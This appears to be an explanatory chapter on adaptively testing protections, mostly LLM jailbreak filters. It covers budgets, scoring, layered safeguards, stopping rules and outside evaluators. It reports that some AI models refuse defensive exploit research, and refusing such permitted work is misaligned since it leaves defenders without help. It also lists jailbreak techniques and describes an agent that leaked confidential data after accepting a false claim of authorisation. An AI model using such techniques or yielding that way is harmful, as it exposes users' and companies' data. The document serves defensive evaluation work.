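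Saarinen is optimistic that software will become more secure as people fix the bugs AI models find, because AI "can't find bugs that aren't there". That depends on the supply of bugs running low, and the team that attacked an IBM system in the 1970s ran out of time before that happened. A company with cheap automated testers can keep looking for much longer and see whether the rate of new finds falls.

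Researchers can also use models to check whether a claimed attack works. In June 2026 four researchers proposed a different attack on HAWK. The attack would have been devastating if several unproved assumptions held. Saarinen implemented it with two models in about two days, using perhaps a few hundred prompts, and found that one assumption failed. A number closely tied to the attack's running time grew from 242 to 87,330 when the dimension of the problem increased from 8 to 16.

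*AutoDojo* (2026) offers an automated adaptive prompt injection attack that designers can run on their own protections. On an agent using GPT-4o mini, five protections had kept the success rate of a fixed attack close to zero. The adaptive attack got past four of them but failed against Progent, which checks an agent's actions from outside the model. This is better evidence for Progent than the earlier test with a single handwritten template.

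However, a test before release covers only the attackers that exist at the time. Apple's team finished its work on MIE in 2025, and Calif got Mythos Preview the following April. A software company can repeat its tests with each new model and send out an update. Apple fixed the two kernel bugs with an update, but it can't change how the processors in phones it has already sold handle tags.

According to Suiche, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refuse this kind of exploit work, even for defensive research. A defender without special permission may therefore have to use a weaker model, while an attacker can download Kimi K3 and face no such refusals.

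Defenders also have to check every plausible report, including the wrong ones, while an attacker needs only one exploit and can run it to see whether it works. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone could run the program and see whether it recovered a key. The attack on weakened AES is too slow to run. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green calls this kind of checking the new bottleneck.

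AI models may help defenders more in building systems than in attacking them. Saarinen expects even casual programmers to start writing formal models and checking their code against them, which used to be too laborious. If AI cuts the work behind a proof like seL4's from person-years to weeks, many more systems could have proofs, and a more capable attacker would then have to look for a false assumption in the proof instead of another bug in the code.

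## How an adaptive evaluation is carried out and when it can stop

Few protections come with a proof like seL4's, so designers still have to learn what they can by attacking them. The procedure that testers of language models follow in 2026 grew out of two guides to attacking image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist of common mistakes in 2019, and Tramèr and colleagues described in 2020 how they devised each of their thirteen attacks.

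Suppose a company runs a chatbot and wants to stop people from using it for fraud. It builds a filter that uses a small model to score each incoming message from 0 to 1 and blocks any message that scores above 0.8. The company has to decide whether to release the filter.

### State the claim

The company claims that someone with an ordinary account and a full description of the filter, who sends up to 200 messages per question, will get useful answers to at most five of 100 questions about committing fraud. This is specific enough to test, whereas "the filter stops fraud" is too vague. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) recommends also writing down the decision that depends on the test, how much uncertainty is acceptable, and which routes of attack the test leaves out. The company's test leaves out attacks that use stolen staff passwords.

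Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising outside evaluations in the same way, around safety claims that the evaluators try to verify or refute. (Apollo studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers.)

The testers also need to define a successful attack, because a message can get past the filter after the attacker has reworded it until it no longer asks for anything harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the filter misses it and the answer is at least as harmful as the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original question.

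### Run known attacks

The testers first run published jailbreaks with the filter off to check that the attacks work, then repeat them with the filter on. They also send several thousand ordinary messages and record how many the filter blocks at different thresholds.

Several items on the 2019 checklist can catch a broken test. For example, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 weakens the filter, so attacks should succeed more often. If they don't, something is wrong with the attacks or the scoring. A tester who writes a new attack program should try it on a filter already known to be bad. Carlini and colleagues say that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and they warn in its first item against following it mindlessly.

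Getting someone else's protection to run can take longer than attacking it. The team that examined nine protections in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them, according to Carlini and colleagues, who ask designers to release the code, the trained model and a single command that runs the whole protection.

### List what the filter relies on

Tramèr and colleagues first read each paper for reasons the protection might still fail, and then studied the protection's source code. For the filter, this might produce the following list.

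| The filter works only if | Known technique to rework |
|---|---|
| one message is enough to reveal a harmful request | spread the request over a conversation |
| the filter understands every language the chatbot does | ask in a language the filter handles badly |
| fraudsters' questions differ from those of honest people | pose as someone who trains bank staff |
| a blocked attacker learns little | revise the message after each block |

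*On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) models attacks on memory protections as a graph that a computer can check. Each node is something an attacker knows or can do, such as writing to any address in memory. Each edge is an action that leads from one node to another, and some actions require two nodes at once. A protection removes edges, and a program then searches for a remaining route from what every attacker starts with to the attacker's goal.

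In the PDF viewer, the guard stops an attacker from using an overlong title to start other programs through the saved address, but the attacker can still do so through the variable that lets documents start programs.

Jacobs and colleagues mapped 40 protections onto a graph with more than 50 edges that a protection could block. They found 55 minimal combinations of early-stage protections that cut every attack route in a C program. If part of the program is in Rust, only four of the 55 still work, because many protections for C let a bad pointer exist and block only its use, whereas Rust code assumes that every pointer it receives is valid. The researchers also removed two basic safeguards that graphics processors lack, non-executable data and read-only code. Every control-flow integrity scheme then left a route open, because an attacker could overwrite the program.

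The researchers built the graph from published attacks, so it can't contain a technique that nobody has thought of. It also represents every blocked edge as completely blocked. A coarse CFI scheme and a precise one can block the same edges, even though an attacker may need only a handful of gadgets to get past the coarse one. Someone therefore still has to attack each edge to test how well it is blocked.

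### Rework known attacks, then design new ones

Tramèr and colleagues started with the simplest attack that might work and made it more complicated only when it failed, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack failed. The testers should likewise ask the fraud questions in Welsh, which takes an afternoon, before they build an automatic search.

An automatic search needs a measure of progress that rises only as the attack gets closer to success. If the testers reward only a low filter score, the search may settle on a harmless message that is no use to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues found the same mistake in many published evaluations, where even a perfect search would have failed because it was optimizing the wrong objective. The testers should therefore reward messages that both pass the filter and get answers useful to an attacker.

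Small changes to an existing attack can be enough to defeat a protection. According to Derya and Sunar, Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack that the designers of Circuit Breakers had used in their own evaluation. The modified attack succeeded every time on both released models.

Once testers have tried all the reworked attacks, they need new ideas. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) distinguish between inventing a new adjustable parameter for an attack and finding the best value for it. They automated the second with reinforcement learning but considered the first too hard to automate. The agents that attacked published classifiers in 2025 did some of both.

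### Attack the whole product, and repeat after every change

The filter scores single messages, but the chatbot remembers the conversation, so the testers have to attack the two together. *GreyZone* (2026) describes an automated attacker that asked an AI agent for confidential information, which the agent refused to give. The attacker then claimed to have authorisation, which the agent accepted, and had the agent contact a second one, and the confidential details were leaked. In another case, the attacker used the application's error messages to improve its requests but never obtained the password. A tester would have missed the leak in the first case by stopping at the refusal, and would have wrongly reported one in the second by counting every cooperative reply as a success.

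After any change to the product, even one that leaves the filter untouched, the testers rerun every attack that ever worked and then search for new ones. For example, if the company replaces the chatbot with a model that understands 40 more languages, the filter can no longer rely on the chatbot failing to understand requests in those languages.

### Score by the best attack on each question

Suppose two attacks each leave the filter 60 percent accurate on the 100 questions, so each gets 40 past it. If they are the same 40, the filter's accuracy against someone who can use both attacks is still 60 percent. If they are different questions, it is 20 percent. The average for each attack is the same in both cases, so the testers have to record the result for every question. The correct score is

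average over questions of (minimum over attacks of accuracy),

and not the minimum over attacks of the average accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues observe that the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result. But scoring each question separately takes no extra work, and it avoids the unhelpful conclusion that filter A is better against one attack and filter B against another. An attacker who tries both methods also sends more messages, all of which must fit within the limit of 200.

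### Plot success against budget

Suppose attackers get answers to two of 100 test questions with ten messages per question, five with 200, and 30 with 2,000. A company that tests with 200 messages can accurately report a 5 percent success rate, but a fraudster who spends a weekend sending more could get six times as many answers. The company would learn this only by measuring how the success rate changes with the number of messages.

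In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) plot such curves with computation on the horizontal axis. They ran three kinds of attack on a version of the Tulu 3 model without safety training. All three succeeded every time within ten steps, but getting half the forbidden requests answered took 59 trillion arithmetic operations per request with the gradient method GCG and 9 trillion with ready-made templates.

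Computation is an imperfect measure of effort. Breaking the largest of three Qwen2.5 models with GCG took 20 times as much computation as breaking the smallest. Most of the difference arises because the largest model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 14 times as much computation. The figures also leave out the human work of inventing the templates. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) records queries, time and computation together, and separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of sampling answers until one is harmful.

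Some runs end before the attack succeeds. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) handles these runs the way medical studies handle data on patients who are still alive when the study ends. The method estimates the share of requests for which every strategy so far has failed, without assuming that the next one would also fail.

A budget curve should include an attacker who repeats the first attempt without revising it. In the Gemini study, several rounds of revision did no better.

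### Two layers that each stop 95 percent

The company might add a second filter, which checks the chatbot's answers. If each filter stops 95 percent of attacks and they fail independently, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent get through. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 5 percent get through, and the second filter adds nothing. In general, if the filters let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that passes both is

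p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0.5 gives 2.6 percent, about ten times the figure for independent filters.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this dependence for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training. They distinguish three easily confused questions: whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when an attacker tunes a separate prompt for each safeguard, whether both safeguards miss the same prompt, and how often an attack on the whole system succeeds.

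When the same attack was run twice on the bare model, the correlation between the two runs in which requests succeeded was 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly above that level. Much of the overlap that the safeguards seemed to have arose because some requests are easier than others. Two safeguards appeared to fail together perfectly, but only because neither had blocked any of the 800 attack prompts.

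One safeguard, a separate guard model, cut the attack's success rate from 74 to 3 percent by itself. With the other six safeguards combined, the attack succeeded 57 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the best of them alone. Multiplying their six separate rates would have predicted 14 percent, which is too low partly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. None of the four pairs that the researchers assembled did better than the stronger of its two safeguards alone.

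All seven safeguards together also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. The guard model's 3 percent rose to 19 percent against a different kind of attack that used a thirtieth of the search budget. These numbers may not hold for newer models, but they are a good reason to attack the assembled product instead of multiplying the safeguards' individual percentages.

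### Who should attack

The filter's designers know it best, but they also have the most to lose if it fails. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to "completely switch their frame of mind" once they start testing. This is hard for someone who has just spent a year working on the filter, so the company should also bring in people who did not build it and whose pay does not depend on the result. A bounty can attract more outside testers.

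Outside evaluators need access and the right to publish what they find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report (METR, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

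The first results show that this independence was only partial. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to tell readers about the removal. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but a report on a filter could have the same problem.

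OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both pilots mainly examine how models behave, rather than whether outsiders can get past a filter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise calls the pilot much more restrictive than promised.

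### When to stop

If the testers fail to refute the company's claim, a critic can always say that they should have tried harder. Carlini and colleagues invite this objection by asking designers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues go further, saying that a protection is trustworthy only if someone has tested it against an optimal attacker. But a company can't pay for unlimited testing, and there is no way for testers to prove that an attack was optimal.

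One way to decide when to stop is to double the effort and see whether the result changes. If an attack gets answers to 12 questions with 400 messages each and 13 with 800, it has probably found most of what it can find. If it gets answers to 21 with 800, stopping at 400 was too early. This check comes from the 2019 checklist. It applies only to the attack being run, because a badly designed attack can stay at zero however long it runs.

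The testers can also set a limit on attack effort in advance and stop when they reach it. The company's claim already sets a limit of 200 messages per question, but it does not limit how long people may spend thinking of attacks. Human effort is hard to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Anthropic estimated the hours participants worked in its first bounty from the periods when they were sending messages, then adjusted the estimate to match a survey. Participants may have overstated their hours in that survey.

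Fixing the budget beforehand matters because stopping when the results look good biases the reported results in that direction. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) discloses that its experimenters decided to stop training after seeing some of the results, partly because of the budget, so readers can allow for this.

Statisticians offer a rule for deciding when to stop, based on how often testers still find something new. Suppose the testers have sorted 200 successful attacks by the weakness each one used. If eight weaknesses appear exactly once, the chance that the next success will reveal a new weakness is about 8/200, or 4 percent. Researchers already use this estimate to decide when to stop a fuzzer. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to ordinary users who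 report bugs before a product's release.

The estimate, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true figure only 53 percent of the time. Like the rule of three, it also applies only to further draws from the same source, and a new attacker may look for exactly the weaknesses that the testers rarely found.

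The most practical rule is to stop when more testing is unlikely to change the decision, which sometimes happens early. *The Illusion of Evaluation* points out that one verified answer that helps someone build a chemical weapon can justify restricting a model, even if nobody knows how often such answers occur.

For less clear cases, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) turns the test results into an estimate of yearly harm. The testers estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of time, with and without the protection. A simulation then starts attempts at random dates. Once a universal jailbreak becomes public in the simulation, attackers progress as if the protection were gone. The simulation adds up the expected damage, which the company can compare with the level it is prepared to accept. If the estimate is a tenth of that level, another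 week of attacks is worth running only if it might plausibly raise the estimate tenfold. The number of attackers, the damage each could do and the date of the jailbreak are all guesses, so the company should check how much changing them affects the estimate.
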